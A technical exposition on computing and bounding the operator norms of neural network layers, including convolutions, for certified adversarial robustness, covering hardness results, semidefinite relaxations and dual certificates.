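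The condition soon fails as kernels are added. The averaging kernel (1, 1) requires neighbouring inputs to have the same flip, and the edge kernel (1, −1) requires opposite flips, so a layer that contains both can't satisfy it. For a fully connected layer with 10 inputs, 10 outputs and no zero weights, only 2¹⁹ of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sign patterns satisfy the condition. Trained weights don't have random signs, but the condition excludes the variety of kernels that a useful first layer needs.

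### Rows and columns of a convolution

The row and column formulas also apply to convolutions. Each row contains one complete kernel across all input channels (red, green and blue for a colour image). So the ∞→∞ norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any one kernel, as long as the kernel fits inside the image at some position.

A column holds every weight that multiplies one input value. When the kernels slide one pixel at a time (a stride of 1), a pixel away from the border passes under every position of every kernel, so its column contains all the weights for its channel, in all the kernels. Lecuyer and colleagues define a column of a convolution this way. With stride 1, their definition gives the exact 1→1 and 1→2 norms unless the image is so small that no pixel is multiplied by every weight for its channel.

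Larger strides change the columns of the layer's matrix. With stride 2, only every second kernel weight in each direction multiplies a given pixel, and which ones do depends on whether the pixel's row and column numbers are odd or even. A 5×5 kernel therefore applies 9, 6, 6 or 4 of its 25 weights to a pixel, and the exact norm is the largest over these four cases. Using all 25 weights gives a valid upper bound, but it can overstate the 1→1 norm by a factor of up to 4 and the 1→2 norm by a factor of up to 2. The two PixelDP networks for handwritten digits and for ImageNet both begin with a stride-2 convolution, so each loses some accuracy or certified radius if the bound uses all the weights. The loss was more severe for the patch layers of Yan and colleagues.

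The kernel (2, −1), applied to a signal of four numbers, shows how stride affects the 1→1 norm. With stride 1, the columns have 1-norms 2, 3, 3 and 1, so the 1→1 norm is 3. With stride 2, the outputs are 2x₁ − x₂ and 2x₃ − x₄. Each input appears in only one output, so the norm is 2.

### The spectral norm of a convolution

Sliding the same kernel along the whole input gives the matrix a structure that makes its singular values easy to find. The cleanest case is circular padding, where the signal wraps around, so that the kernel reads the first number again after the last. The matrix for the kernel (2, −1) on four numbers is then

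```
 2  −1   0   0
 0   2  −1   0
 0   0   2  −1
−1   0   0   2
```

If the input to the circular convolution is a wave with frequency ω and entries e^(iωj) at positions j = 1, …, 4, the output at position j is 2e^(iωj) − e^(iω(j+1)). This is the same wave multiplied by 2 − e^(iω). On n positions, n waves fit exactly, with frequencies 0, 2π/n, 4π/n and so on, and they are perpendicular to one another. The singular values are therefore the absolute values of the multipliers, here √(5 − 4 cos ω). The four frequencies give 1, √5, 3 and √5, so the spectral norm is 3. The alternating signal (1, −1, 1, −1) is stretched the most, becoming (3, −3, 3, −3).

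A layer with several channels has, at each frequency, a small matrix of multipliers with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018) proved in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* that the singular values of these matrices, taken together, are exactly those of the layer. Their two-line code takes a Fourier transform of the kernel and then applies a standard singular value routine.

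For an n×n image with m input and m output channels, the computation grows as n²m²(m + log n), compared with n⁶m³ for the full matrix. At n = 32 and m = 64, it is roughly a million times smaller. A first layer with three colour channels in and 64 out needs even less computation, since a 32×32 image requires the singular values of 1,024 matrices of size 64×3.

Most image networks instead use zero padding, which surrounds the image with zeros. The matrix is still constant along its diagonals but no longer wraps around, as *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) shows, so waves no longer pass through unchanged near the edges. Researchers often treat the circular layer as an approximation, as in *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020), which studies large inputs.

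The circular approximation can underestimate the norm of a zero-padded layer, which can make a certificate invalid. For the kernel (2, −1) on three numbers, the circular layer has frequencies 0, 2π/3 and 4π/3. These don't include π, where the kernel's frequency response peaks, and the layer's spectral norm is √7 ≈ 2.65. The zero-padded layer, with outputs 2x₁ − x₂, 2x₂ − x₃ and 2x₃, has spectral norm 2.76.

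The circular layer's spectral norm is an upper bound on the zero-padded layer's if the image is first placed on a larger canvas of zeros, whose height and width exceed the image's by at least the kernel width minus 1. The wrapped-around positions then contain only zeros, so the circular layer reproduces every output of the zero-padded one and adds a few more. For the three-number signal, a canvas of four positions gives a bound of 3.

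*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) gives two other methods. The first runs Gram iteration on the small matrices of the circular layer and multiplies the result by a correction factor, which approaches 1 as the image grows relative to the kernel. The second works directly on the kernel and needs no Fourier transform.

The second route uses the fact that, away from the borders, WᵀW is also a convolution. Its kernel comes from sliding the original kernel along itself and summing the products at each shift. For (2, −1) this gives (−2, 5, −2), so the absolute entries in any row of WᵀW sum to at most 9. That sum bounds every eigenvalue λ, because if WᵀWz = λz, then WᵀW multiplies the ∞-norm of z by |λ|, which can't exceed the matrix's ∞→∞ norm. The spectral norm of the layer is therefore at most √9 = 3. When the first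 step gives a loose bound, repeating it with the new kernel tightens the bound.

Because this bound doesn't depend on the image size, it takes little compute for large images but can be slightly above the true norm for very small ones. In this example, the bound is 3 and the true norm is 2.76.

The 2024 paper tested the methods on random 3×3 kernels with 32×32 inputs and up to 32 channels, which is small enough to build the full matrix and compute its norm directly. Six rounds of Gram iteration on the kernel gave the most accurate values and took little computation. Even after 100 rounds, power iteration gave values below the true norm. Some older bounds have the same weakness, though it is harder to see. Their formulas are valid upper bounds, but the programs evaluate them by power iteration, so the computed values are no longer guaranteed to be upper bounds.

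A stride above 1 discards some of the outputs of the stride-1 layer. Removing outputs can't increase the norm of an output change, so the stride-1 norm is still an upper bound. Under circular padding, we can compute the exact norm by splitting the input by position and treating the parts as extra channels. With stride 2, a signal becomes two half-length signals, one of odd-numbered entries and one of even-numbered entries, and an image becomes four smaller images. The layer is then a stride-1 convolution with more channels, so the Fourier method applies. For the kernel (2, −1) with stride 2, each output combines one odd and one even entry with weights 2 and −1, so the norm is √5 ≈ 2.24, compared with 3 at stride 1.

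None of this carries over to the ∞→2 norm of a convolution, because splitting a signal into waves preserves its Euclidean length but not its ∞-norm.

### The reshaped kernel

Software stores the weights of a convolution as a compact block of numbers, which can be flattened into a small matrix with one row per kernel. Sedghi and colleagues note that the spectral norm of this matrix is often quite different from the norm of the layer. They still call it a useful heuristic for discouraging large weights in training, which is how Yoshida and Miyato used it in 2017.

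The kernel (1, 1)/√2 has spectral norm 1 when reshaped into a 1×2 matrix. As a stride-1 convolution with circular padding, it turns a constant signal of 1s into a constant signal of √2 ≈ 1.414, and its spectral norm is √2. The matrix norm is smaller because each input feeds two outputs in the convolution, and the matrix contains only one of them. Without padding, the convolution's norm is slightly lower, 1.307 for four inputs, and approaches √2 as the signal gets longer.

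With stride 2 the outputs are (x₁ + x₂)/√2, (x₃ + x₄)/√2 and so on. No input appears in more than one output, so the rows of the full matrix are orthonormal and its norm is exactly 1. The shortcut is therefore correct whenever the stride is at least the kernel width, as in the patch layer of an image transformer.

In every other case its error is on the unsafe side. Let r be the norm of the reshaped matrix. An attacker can place the worst patch at one position of an otherwise unchanged image, and the outputs at that position alone then change by r times the length of the perturbation. So the layer's norm is at least r. In the other direction, with kernels of width k and stride s, each pixel lies in at most ⌈k/s⌉² patches (k/s rounded up, then squared). The squared lengths of all the patches therefore add up to at most ⌈k/s⌉² times the squared length of the image change, which gives

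r ≤ spectral norm of the layer ≤ ⌈k/s⌉ × r.

For a 5×5 kernel with stride 1, the shortcut can be too low by a factor of 5. The upper end of this range is a safe bound, though often a loose one, as long as r is computed exactly or bounded from above.

PixelDP's defence against 2-norm attacks depends on this distinction, since it sets the noise on the assumption that the first layer has spectral norm 1. Lecuyer and colleagues enforce this by adjusting the weights after every training step, using a projection from Cisse and colleagues' work on Parseval networks. Their code is public, but when describing the training procedure in the paper, they do not specify whether the projection acts on the full convolution matrix or on the reshaped kernel.

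The two readings give different norms for their digit network. Its first layer has 32 kernels of size 5×5 with stride 2, so the reshaped matrix is 32×25. Suppose all 25 of its singular values equal 1. The matrix then preserves the length of every patch, so the squared length of the layer's output is the sum of the squared lengths of the patches. A pixel can lie in as many as nine patches, and a change to such a pixel alone changes the output by three times as much, so the layer's spectral norm is 3. If the noise were set for a norm of 1, the certified radii would be three times too large.

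A scaling factor would prevent this. According to Sedghi and colleagues, Cisse and colleagues multiplied each layer's output by 1/√(2k + 1) for k×k kernels, which would reduce the 3 to 0.90 for k = 5. PixelDP's training description mentions no such factor, though the code may apply one. Computing the trained layer's spectral norm with the network's stride and padding would settle the question for any given model.

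## Why the remaining norm pairs are hard to compute

PixelDP needs three norms that row formulas, column formulas and singular values do not give: the ∞→1 and ∞→2 norms for ∞-norm attacks, and the 2→1 norm for 2-norm attacks with Laplace noise. By duality, the 2→1 norm of W equals the ∞→2 norm of Wᵀ, so only two distinct problems remain.

### Reducing the search to sign vectors

Under an ∞-norm budget of 1, some worst-case change moves every input by exactly +1 or −1. Lewis (2010), in *A top nine list*, proves this from the shape of the region. The inputs with ∞-norm at most 1 form a cube, and its corners are the 2ⁿ vectors whose entries are all +1 or −1. Every x in the cube is a weighted average λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … of corners, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. By the triangle inequality,

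q-norm of Wx ≤ λ₁ × (q-norm of Wu₁) + λ₂ × (q-norm of Wu₂) + …

The right-hand side is an average, so at least one corner does as well as x. This holds for every q.

The example matrix, with rows (1, 2) and (3, −1), has four corners to try. Flipping every sign only flips the output, so two are enough:

| Input change | Output change | 1-norm | 2-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 2) | 5 | √13 ≈ 3.606 |
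| (1, −1) | (−1, 4) | 5 | √17 ≈ 4.123 |

The ∞→1 norm is 5, which both corners reach, and the ∞→2 norm is 4.123.

By duality, the 2→1 norm is the largest Euclidean length of Wᵀu over all sign vectors u, which have one sign per output. In the example, u = (1, 1) gives (4, 1), of length √17, and u = (1, −1) gives (−2, 3), of length √13. The 2→1 norm is therefore √17, which equals the ∞→2 norm only by coincidence.

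We can compute the ∞→1 norm by enumerating the signs of the inputs or those of the outputs, whichever are fewer. A layer with 10 outputs requires trying 512 pairs of opposite sign vectors, regardless of the number of pixels. But the first layer of an image network usually has hundreds or thousands of both inputs and outputs. Enumerating the signs of 784 pixels would require trying 2⁷⁸³ pairs, about 5 × 10²³⁵.

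### The reduction from maximum cut

To prove that a norm is hard to compute, we need to show that a fast algorithm for it would also solve another problem that researchers already believe to be intractable. Having 2ⁿ corners to check isn't enough, because there are just as many for a matrix without negative entries, where the best one is always (1, 1, …, 1).

That other problem is maximum cut. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined in pairs by edges. The task is to split the vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Maximum cut is NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. P = NP is the statement that every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm, and most researchers think it is false.

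Hendrickx and Olshevsky (2009), in *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1,2,∞*, turn a graph into a matrix B with one column per vertex and one row per edge. The row has +1 at one end of its edge, −1 at the other end, and zeros elsewhere. A sign vector x then describes a split of the vertices, with +1 for one group and −1 for the other. The output for an edge between vertices i and j is xᵢ − xⱼ, which is 0 if both lie in the same group and ±2 if the edge crosses. So Bx has one entry of magnitude 2 for each crossing edge, and taking the best x gives

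- (∞→2 norm of B)² = 4 × maximum cut;
- ∞→1 norm of B = 2 × maximum cut.

For a triangle, the matrix is

```
1  −1   0
0   1  −1
1   0  −1
```

The split (1, 1, −1) gives the output (0, 2, 2), whose squared length is 8, so it cuts two edges. No split cuts all three edges, because two of the three vertices always share a group. So the maximum cut is 2, the ∞→2 norm is √8 ≈ 2.83 and the ∞→1 norm is 4.

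B can be constructed in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for either norm would solve maximum cut in polynomial time. Transposing B gives the same conclusion for the 2→1 norm. Hendrickx and Olshevsky credit earlier proofs to Rohn, for the ∞→1 norm, and to Steinberg, whose 2005 thesis covers every pair with p greater than q.

The matrix B is mostly zeros, unlike the weight matrix of a fully connected layer, but the problem is no easier for dense matrices in general. *On the Complexity of Robust PCA and ℓ1-norm Low-Rank Matrix Approximation* (2015) proves that computing the ∞→1 norm is NP-hard even when every entry of the matrix is +1 or −1.

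The reduction is a particular problem for certification, which requires proof that the norm is at most some value. Proving that the norm is at least some value is easier, because checking a single sign vector is enough. If every true upper bound had a short proof that was quick to check, so would every true statement that a graph has no cut larger than k. That would imply NP = coNP, which researchers consider almost as unlikely as P = NP. A dual certificate can still prove an upper bound quickly, but for some matrices that bound has to lie above the true norm.

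The ∞→1 problem also appears deeper in a network. An attention head in a transformer scores a query token z against a key token z′ by z·(Mz′), where M is a matrix of weights. If each entry of both tokens can range from −1 to 1, the largest score is the ∞→1 norm of M. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that finding the worst-case output of such a head is NP-hard when tokens vary in boxes, even with two tokens. If the query is fixed, the exact worst case can be computed in polynomial time, so the difficulty comes from the product of two varying tokens, not from the softmax.

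### How close an approximation can get

A certificate could easily tolerate a norm that is 1% too high. Unfortunately, guaranteeing even that accuracy is NP-hard. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm always returns a number U between the true ∞→2 norm and c times the true norm. Applied to the matrix B, it gives

(maximum cut)/c² ≤ U²/(4c²) ≤ maximum cut.

Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always return a value that is above 16/17 of the maximum cut but does not exceed it. So c² must be at least 17/16, and c at least 1.031. The ∞→1 norm is not squared, so there c itself must be at least 17/16 ≈ 1.063. Hendrickx and Olshevsky used Håstad's theorem in this way to rule out arbitrarily accurate polynomial-time algorithms for every ∞→q norm with q finite.

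Later work raised these thresholds considerably. For a standard normal random number g, let γᵣ be the r-th root of the average of |g|^r, so γ₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 and γ₂ = 1. Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Inapproximability of Matrix p→q Norms*, proved that when p is at least 2 and q is at most 2, it is NP-hard to approximate the p→q norm within any factor smaller than

1/(γ_p* × γ_q), where p* is the dual exponent of p.

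For the ∞→2 and 2→1 norms, this threshold is √(π/2) ≈ 1.253. An algorithm by Steinberg achieves this factor, so it is the best possible in polynomial time, assuming P ≠ NP. An upper bound with this guarantee gives a certified radius at least about 80% as large as the exact norm would give.

The ∞→1 norm is less well understood. Briët, Regev and Saket established a hardness threshold of π/2 ≈ 1.571, but the best general guarantee comes from a semidefinite relaxation whose worst-case factor is Grothendieck's constant, K_G. The exact value of K_G is unknown. Davie and Reeds independently proved that it is at least 1.6769, as *The Grothendieck Constant is Strictly Larger than Davie-Reeds' Bound* (2026) recounts, and Krivine proved in 1977 that it is at most 1.7823. Saha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant*, narrow the range to between 6π/11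 ≈ 1.714 and about 1.7818. Their paper is a recent preprint produced with the help of an AI research system, but the gap between the hardness threshold and the relaxation's guarantee doesn't depend on it, because the older lower bound is already well above π/2.

In the review of related work in *Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2→q Norm, and Applications*, Hopkins and Tiegel (2026) mention that a constant factor of at most π/2 is achievable whenever 2 lies between q and p. That range includes the ∞→1 norm, for which no such algorithm is known. Raghavendra and Steurer showed that K_G, which is larger than π/2, is the best possible factor for this norm under the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproved but widely used assumption about the hardness of certain constraint puzzles. If that conjecture holds and P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can achieve a factor of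 π/2 for general matrices.

The factor π/2 is correct for the ∞→1 norm of positive semidefinite matrices, which may be where the summary's figure comes from. The ∞→1 norm of WᵀW is the largest value of (Wy)·(Wx) over sign vectors x and y. The maximum occurs when x and y both equal the worst-case corner for W, so this norm is the square of the ∞→2 norm of W. In the example, WᵀW has rows (10, −1) and (−1, 5) and maps (1, −1) to (11, −6), whose 1-norm is 17. A factor of π/2 for the square is a factor of √(π/2) for the norm, which agrees with Steinberg's result.

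For other exponents with p above 2 and q below 2, the gap between algorithms and hardness results is small. In *Some Applications and Limitations of Convex Optimization Hierarchies for Discrete and Continuous*, Ghosh (2025) describes an algorithm whose approximation factor is at most about 1.144 times the hardness threshold.

### Other exponents

How well an algorithm can approximate a norm depends mainly on which exponent is larger and whether 2 lies between them. The "guarantee" column below gives the best factor that a polynomial-time algorithm is known to achieve on every matrix. The last three rows exclude the easy cases in the first row.

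| Exponents | Example | Guarantee | Known limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1, or q = ∞, or p = q = 2 | 1→2 | exact, or as accurate as desired | none |
| p ≥ q, with 2 between them | ∞→2, 2→1 | √(π/2) ≈ 1.253 | no smaller factor unless P = NP |
| p ≥ q, with 2 between them | ∞→1 | K_G, at most 1.782 | no factor below π/2 ≈ 1.571 unless P = NP |
| p ≥ q, with 2 outside | 4→3 | grows with the matrix | no constant factor unless P = NP |
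| p < q, with 2 outside | 3→4 | grows with the matrix | no constant factor unless NP has fast randomised algorithms |
| p < q, with 2 at an end or between | 2→4 | d^(1/8) for d inputs | no constant factor under a stronger assumption |

When p is at least q and both lie on the same side of 2, Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the norm within a constant factor unless P = NP. They start with p = q, where they can amplify a small gap. Replacing each entry wᵢⱼ of W by the block wᵢⱼW squares the norm exactly. If it is hard to tell a norm of 1 from a norm of 1.01, then combining 70 copies of W this way makes it hard to tell 1 from 2, and the matrix is still of polynomial size. More copies give any constant. They then convert these hard matrices into hard matrices for p > q.

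The same trick doesn't work for the ∞→2 norm, because the larger matrix's norm can exceed the square of the original's. For the triangle, the squared ∞→2 norm is 8, so the 9×9 block matrix would have squared norm 8² = 64 if norms multiplied. But it maps the sign vector with −1 at positions 1, 5 and 9 and +1 elsewhere to a vector of squared length 72. The hardness gap therefore need not grow with the matrix, which is consistent with the constant-factor algorithms known for this norm.

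Norms with p below q are called hypercontractive, and proving hardness for them took longer. When q is large, an x concentrated on a few inputs can give a large output norm without encoding a solution to the original problem in the reduction. Bhattiprolu and colleagues avoided this difficulty when 2 lies outside the range from p to q. For 2 < p < q, they start from a matrix W whose p→2 norm is hard to approximate and multiply it by a large random matrix G. With suitable scaling, the q-norm of Gy is close to the Euclidean length of y for every y, so the p→q norm of GW is close to the p→2 norm of W. The case 1 < p < q < 2 follows by duality. These were the first NP-hardness results for approximating hypercontractive norms within a constant factor.

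In 2012, Barak, Brandão and co-authors showed that it is NP-hard to approximate the 2→4 norm within a factor of 1 plus a margin that shrinks as the matrix grows. They also showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it within any constant factor if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This hypothesis is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP and roughly states that solving general logic puzzles takes exponential time. A simple eigenvalue method guarantees a factor of d^(1/4), where d is the number of inputs, and earlier work had improved this to d^(1/6).

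Hopkins and Tiegel reduced the factor to d^(1/8) in May 2026. Their algorithm builds a short list of input directions: single inputs, the rows of the matrix scaled to length 1, and the leading eigenvectors of some matrices computed from it. The largest amplification along these directions is a lower bound on the norm, and multiplying it by d^(1/8) gives a proven upper bound. With 784 inputs, the factor is 2.3, compared with 5.3 for the simple method.

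*Entrywise Low-Rank Approximation and Matrix p→q Norms via Global Correlation Rounding* (2026) gives another algorithm for p < q, which bounds the additive error instead. It runs in polynomial time for any fixed error level ε, but the exponent grows in proportion to ε^(−4q), which is 65,536 for q = 4 and ε = 0.5. The result is therefore only of theoretical interest.

First-layer certification doesn't need the hard hypercontractive cases. With input exponents 1, 2 and ∞ and output exponents 1 and 2, the only pair with p below q is 1→2, and that norm is the length of the longest column. A hard case would arise only with an unusual attack model. For example, using Gaussian noise to certify against an attacker with a 1.5-norm budget would require the 1.5→2 norm of W, which equals the 2→3 norm of Wᵀ.

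### Layers that escape the worst case

NP-hardness means that no fast algorithm works on every matrix (unless P = NP), but the norm of a particular layer may still be easy to compute. If the columns of W are orthonormal, W preserves Euclidean length, so its ∞→2 norm is exactly √n. If every row of W is a multiple of one vector v, then Wx = (v·x)u for some vector u, and the p→q norm of W is the q-norm of u times the p*-norm of v.

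*On the Induced Norms of Matrices and Grothendieck problems* (Truong and Duong, 2026) collects exact formulas of this kind, including the one for such rank-one matrices. Its formula for Hadamard matrices, which have entries ±1 and perpendicular rows, fails for some exponents, although Truong and Duong claim that their formulas hold for all of them. For the 4×4 Hadamard matrix divided by 2, the formula gives an ∞→1 norm of √4 = 2, but the input (1, 1, 1, −1) produces four outputs of magnitude 1, so the norm is at least 4. The proof requires an output exponent of at least 2. Using the formula for Laplace noise, where the output exponent is 1, would make the certificate unsafe.

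The patch layer of an image transformer is a more practical exception. In Yan and colleagues' model, no pixel affects more than one 4×4 patch. An ∞-norm budget applies to every pixel separately, which lets an attacker use the worst perturbation in all patches at once. The squared lengths of the patch outputs add up, and a 32×32 image has 64 patches, so

∞→2 norm of the layer = √64 × ∞→2 norm of the map for one patch.

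With three colour channels, a patch has 48 input values and 2⁴⁷ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁴ pairs of sign vectors. Searching them all is a large computation but feasible on current hardware, whereas treating the image as a single block of 3072 values would leave 2³⁰⁷¹ pairs. The overlapping patches of an ordinary convolution can't be searched separately, because the worst perturbation for one patch also fixes some of the pixels in its neighbours.

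## Upper bounds when exact computation is hard

When the exact ∞→2 norm of a first layer is too hard to compute, a certificate has to use an upper bound. Overestimating the norm by 10% shrinks the certified radius by about 9%. Lecuyer and colleagues used two upper bounds that take little computation. They called both suboptimal and, after rudimentary tests against ∞-norm attacks, concluded that a practical defence would need tighter ones.

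### Converting between norms

Both bounds follow from the inequalities between norms. An input change of ∞-norm 1 has a 2-norm of at most √n, which gives the spectral bound:

∞→2 norm of W ≤ √n × spectral norm of W.

The other bound works from the output side. No output can change by more than the largest row 1-norm, and m changes of at most that size have a 2-norm of at most √m times as much. This gives the largest-row bound:

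∞→2 norm of W ≤ √m × largest 1-norm of a row of W.

Output i changes by at most the 1-norm of row i, so the 2-norm of the whole output change is at most the square root of the sum of the squared row 1-norms. This all-rows bound never exceeds the largest-row bound, which treats every row as if it were the largest, and it takes no more work to compute. It is exact when a single sign vector maximizes the change in every output at once, as (1, 1, …, 1) does for a matrix without negative entries.

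For the example matrix, with a true norm of 4.123, the spectral bound is 4.515, the largest-row bound is √2 × 4 ≈ 5.657, and the all-rows bound is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

Lecuyer and colleagues introduce their two bounds in a sentence about both the ∞→1 and ∞→2 norms, but the bounds hold only for ∞→2. For example, the ∞→1 norm of an n × n identity matrix is n, while both bounds give √n. For a network with Laplace noise, each bound must be multiplied by √m.

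The spectral bound can be too large by a factor of √n. For example, a matrix whose only non-zero entry is a 1 has spectral norm and ∞→2 norm both equal to 1, but with 784 inputs the bound is 28. The bound is also loose for less extreme matrices. Truong and Duong's formula gives the ∞→2 norm of a diagonal matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared diagonal entries. A layer that multiplies one pixel by 10 and leaves the other 783 unchanged therefore has norm √883 ≈ 29.7, while the spectral bound is 280.

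The all-rows bound is exact for diagonal matrices but loose for dense matrices whose rows are maximized by conflicting sign vectors. The 4×4 Hadamard matrix divided by 2 has an ∞→2 norm of 2, which the spectral bound gives exactly, but each of its rows has 1-norm 2, so the all-rows bound is 4. For larger Hadamard matrices, the ratio of the all-rows bound to the true norm again grows as √n.

The ∞→2 norm of W is at least its Frobenius norm. The squared length of Wx, averaged over all sign vectors x, equals the sum of the squared weights, because the products xⱼxₖ of different entries average to zero. Some sign vector gives a squared length at least as large as this average, which proves the bound. In the example, the squared lengths 13 and 17 average to 15, the sum of the squared entries.

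### The semidefinite relaxation

With M = WᵀW, the squared length of Wx is xᵀMx, the sum of Mⱼₖxⱼxₖ over all j and k. The squared ∞→2 norm of W is the maximum of this sum over all x with entries between −1 and 1. The standard relaxation, which Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) use for certification in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, treats the products xⱼxₖ as the unknowns. If X is the matrix with entries Xⱼₖ = xⱼxₖ, the quantity to maximise is the sum of all MⱼₖXⱼₖ, which is linear in X.

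A matrix X that comes from a real input change x has no negative eigenvalues, and its diagonal entries xⱼ² are at most 1. It also has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of one another. The rank condition is what makes the problem hard, and the relaxation drops it:

maximise the sum of all MⱼₖXⱼₖ, over symmetric X with no negative eigenvalues and every Xⱼⱼ ≤ 1.

Every permitted x still gives a permitted X with the same value, so the maximum is at least the squared norm. The permitted matrices form a convex set and the objective is linear, so every local maximum is global. The problem is a semidefinite program, which standard methods solve to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time.

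A matrix X with no negative eigenvalues and 1s on the diagonal is a table of inner products, Xⱼₖ = vⱼ·vₖ, for some unit vectors v₁, …, vₙ. In the original problem, each vector has a single entry, +1 or −1. The relaxation lets the vectors point in any direction in n-dimensional space, so the vectors for two inputs can be partly aligned.

For the example matrix, M has rows (10, −1) and (−1, 5). The best X has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which is the table for two opposite vectors. Its value is 10 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 17, and the square root of 17 is the true norm.

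### Dual certificates

A solver that stops early returns an X whose value is below the maximum, and the root of that value may be below the true norm. A safe bound has to come from the other side. Suppose we have one weight yⱼ per input, and write diag(y) for the matrix with these weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If diag(y) − M has no negative eigenvalues, then for every x with entries between −1 and 1,

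xᵀMx ≤ y₁x₁² + … + yₙxₙ² ≤ y₁ + … + yₙ.

The left inequality is what "no negative eigenvalues" means. The right one holds because each xⱼ² is at most 1 and no weight is negative (yⱼ must be at least Mⱼⱼ, which is a sum of squares). Hence

∞→2 norm of W ≤ √(y₁ + … + yₙ).

This is the dual certificate, and anyone can check it by computing the smallest eigenvalue of diag(y) − M, without knowing how the weights were found. Finding the weights with the smallest sum is also a semidefinite program. It is the dual of the relaxation and has the same optimal value.

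For the example matrix, y = (11, 6) makes both rows of diag(y) − M equal to (1, 1). The eigenvalues are then 2 and 0, neither of which is negative, so the norm is at most √(11 + 6) = √17. The input change (1, −1) reaches this bound, so the norm is exactly √17.

Those weights come from setting yⱼ to the sum of the absolute values in row j of M, which works for every layer. Each diagonal entry of diag(y) − M is then at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, and a symmetric matrix with this property has no negative eigenvalues. So the square root of the sum of all absolute entries of WᵀW is always an upper bound. It never exceeds the all-rows bound, and it is exact with two inputs, because their signs can be chosen to match the sign of the single off-diagonal value in WᵀW.

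Equal weights recover the spectral bound. If every yⱼ equals the largest eigenvalue λ of M, then diag(y) − M has no negative eigenvalues and the weights sum to nλ, so the bound is √(nλ), which is √n times the spectral norm. Awasthi and colleagues prove a more general version. For any positive numbers α₁, …, αₙ that sum to n, let λ instead be the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries Mⱼₖ/√(αⱼαₖ). Then the weights yⱼ = λαⱼ are valid, and the bound is again √(nλ).

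The spectral bound encloses the cube of permitted input changes in a sphere through its corners and finds the worst point on the sphere. Unequal weights replace the sphere with an ellipsoid through the same corners, and the relaxation amounts to choosing the best ellipsoid, which in the example is the ellipse 11x₁² + 6x₂² = 17. For the matrix with a single non-zero entry, a weight of 1 on the corresponding input and 0 on the rest gives the exact norm, whereas equal weights overestimate it by a factor of √n. The relaxation is never worse than any of the simple bounds, because each of them either corresponds to some valid weights or exceeds a bound that does.

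### A matrix with a gap

With three inputs, the relaxation can exceed the true norm. Take the layer that subtracts the mean of its three inputs from each of them. This is the projection of three-dimensional space onto the plane perpendicular to (1, 1, 1), with the matrix

```
 2/3  −1/3  −1/3
−1/3   2/3  −1/3
−1/3  −1/3   2/3
```

For a sign vector whose entries sum to s, the squared output length is 3 − s²/3. Three signs can't sum to zero, so the length is greatest when s = ±1, and the norm is √(8/3) ≈ 1.633. The relaxation replaces the signs with unit vectors, which sum to zero if they lie in a plane at angles of 120°. Each pair then has inner product −1/2, and the relaxation has the value 3. The weights (1, 1, 1) give a matching upper bound, so the best bound from the relaxation is √3 ≈ 1.732, about 6% above the true norm. The relaxation overestimates the maximum cut of a triangle for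 the same reason, because the triangle's matrix B satisfies BᵀB = 3 times this projection.

| Bound on the ∞→2 norm | Example matrix | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| True norm | 4.123 | 1.633 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 4.123 | 1.732 |
| Absolute entries of WᵀW | 4.123 | 2 |
| Spectral bound | 4.515 | 1.732 |
| All-rows bound | 5 | 2.309 |
| Largest-row bound | 5.657 | 2.309 |

### Why the gap is at most π/2

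Nesterov proved in 1998 that the relaxation's value is never more than π/2 times the squared norm. The proof turns the unit vectors back into signs at random and shows that not much gets lost:

1. Take the best X. Raising its diagonal entries to 1 can't lower its value, because no Mⱼⱼ is negative, so write Xⱼₖ = vⱼ·vₖ with unit vectors.
2. Pick a direction g uniformly at random. Set xⱼ = 1 if vⱼ·g is positive and xⱼ = −1 if it is negative.
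3. Two vectors at an angle θ get opposite signs with probability θ/π. The average of xⱼxₖ is therefore 1 − 2θ/π, which equals (2/π)·arcsin(Xⱼₖ).
4. So the average of xᵀMx is 2/π times the sum of all Mⱼₖ·arcsin(Xⱼₖ).

It remains to show that replacing arcsin(Xⱼₖ) with Xⱼₖ can't increase this sum. The difference has the power series

arcsin(t) − t = t³/6 + 3t⁵/40 + …,

in which every coefficient is positive. The matrix with entries Xⱼₖ³ has no negative eigenvalues, because it too is a table of inner products, for the longer vectors that list all products of three entries of vⱼ. The same goes for every other power, and so the matrix D with entries arcsin(Xⱼₖ) − Xⱼₖ has no negative eigenvalues either. Since M = WᵀW, the sum of all MⱼₖDⱼₖ equals the sum of wᵀDw over the rows w of W, and none of these terms is negative.

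The average of xᵀMx is thus at least 2/π times the relaxation's value. Some sign vector does at least as well as the average, which gives

(2/π) × relaxation's value ≤ squared ∞→2 norm ≤ relaxation's value.

Taking roots, the bound is at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.253 times the true norm.

For a particular layer, the gap is often smaller, and the same rounding can measure it. Each random direction gives a sign vector, and the length of the longest output found is a lower estimate of the norm, which can be compared with the upper bound. For the projection, almost every direction g separates one of the three vectors from the other two, so a single draw finds the optimum of 8/3. The theorem guarantees only 3 × 2/π ≈ 1.91.

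The factor √(π/2) equals the hardness threshold of Bhattiprolu and colleagues, so no efficient method can guarantee a smaller factor unless P = NP. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2019) points out that the loss is unavoidable even for projections.

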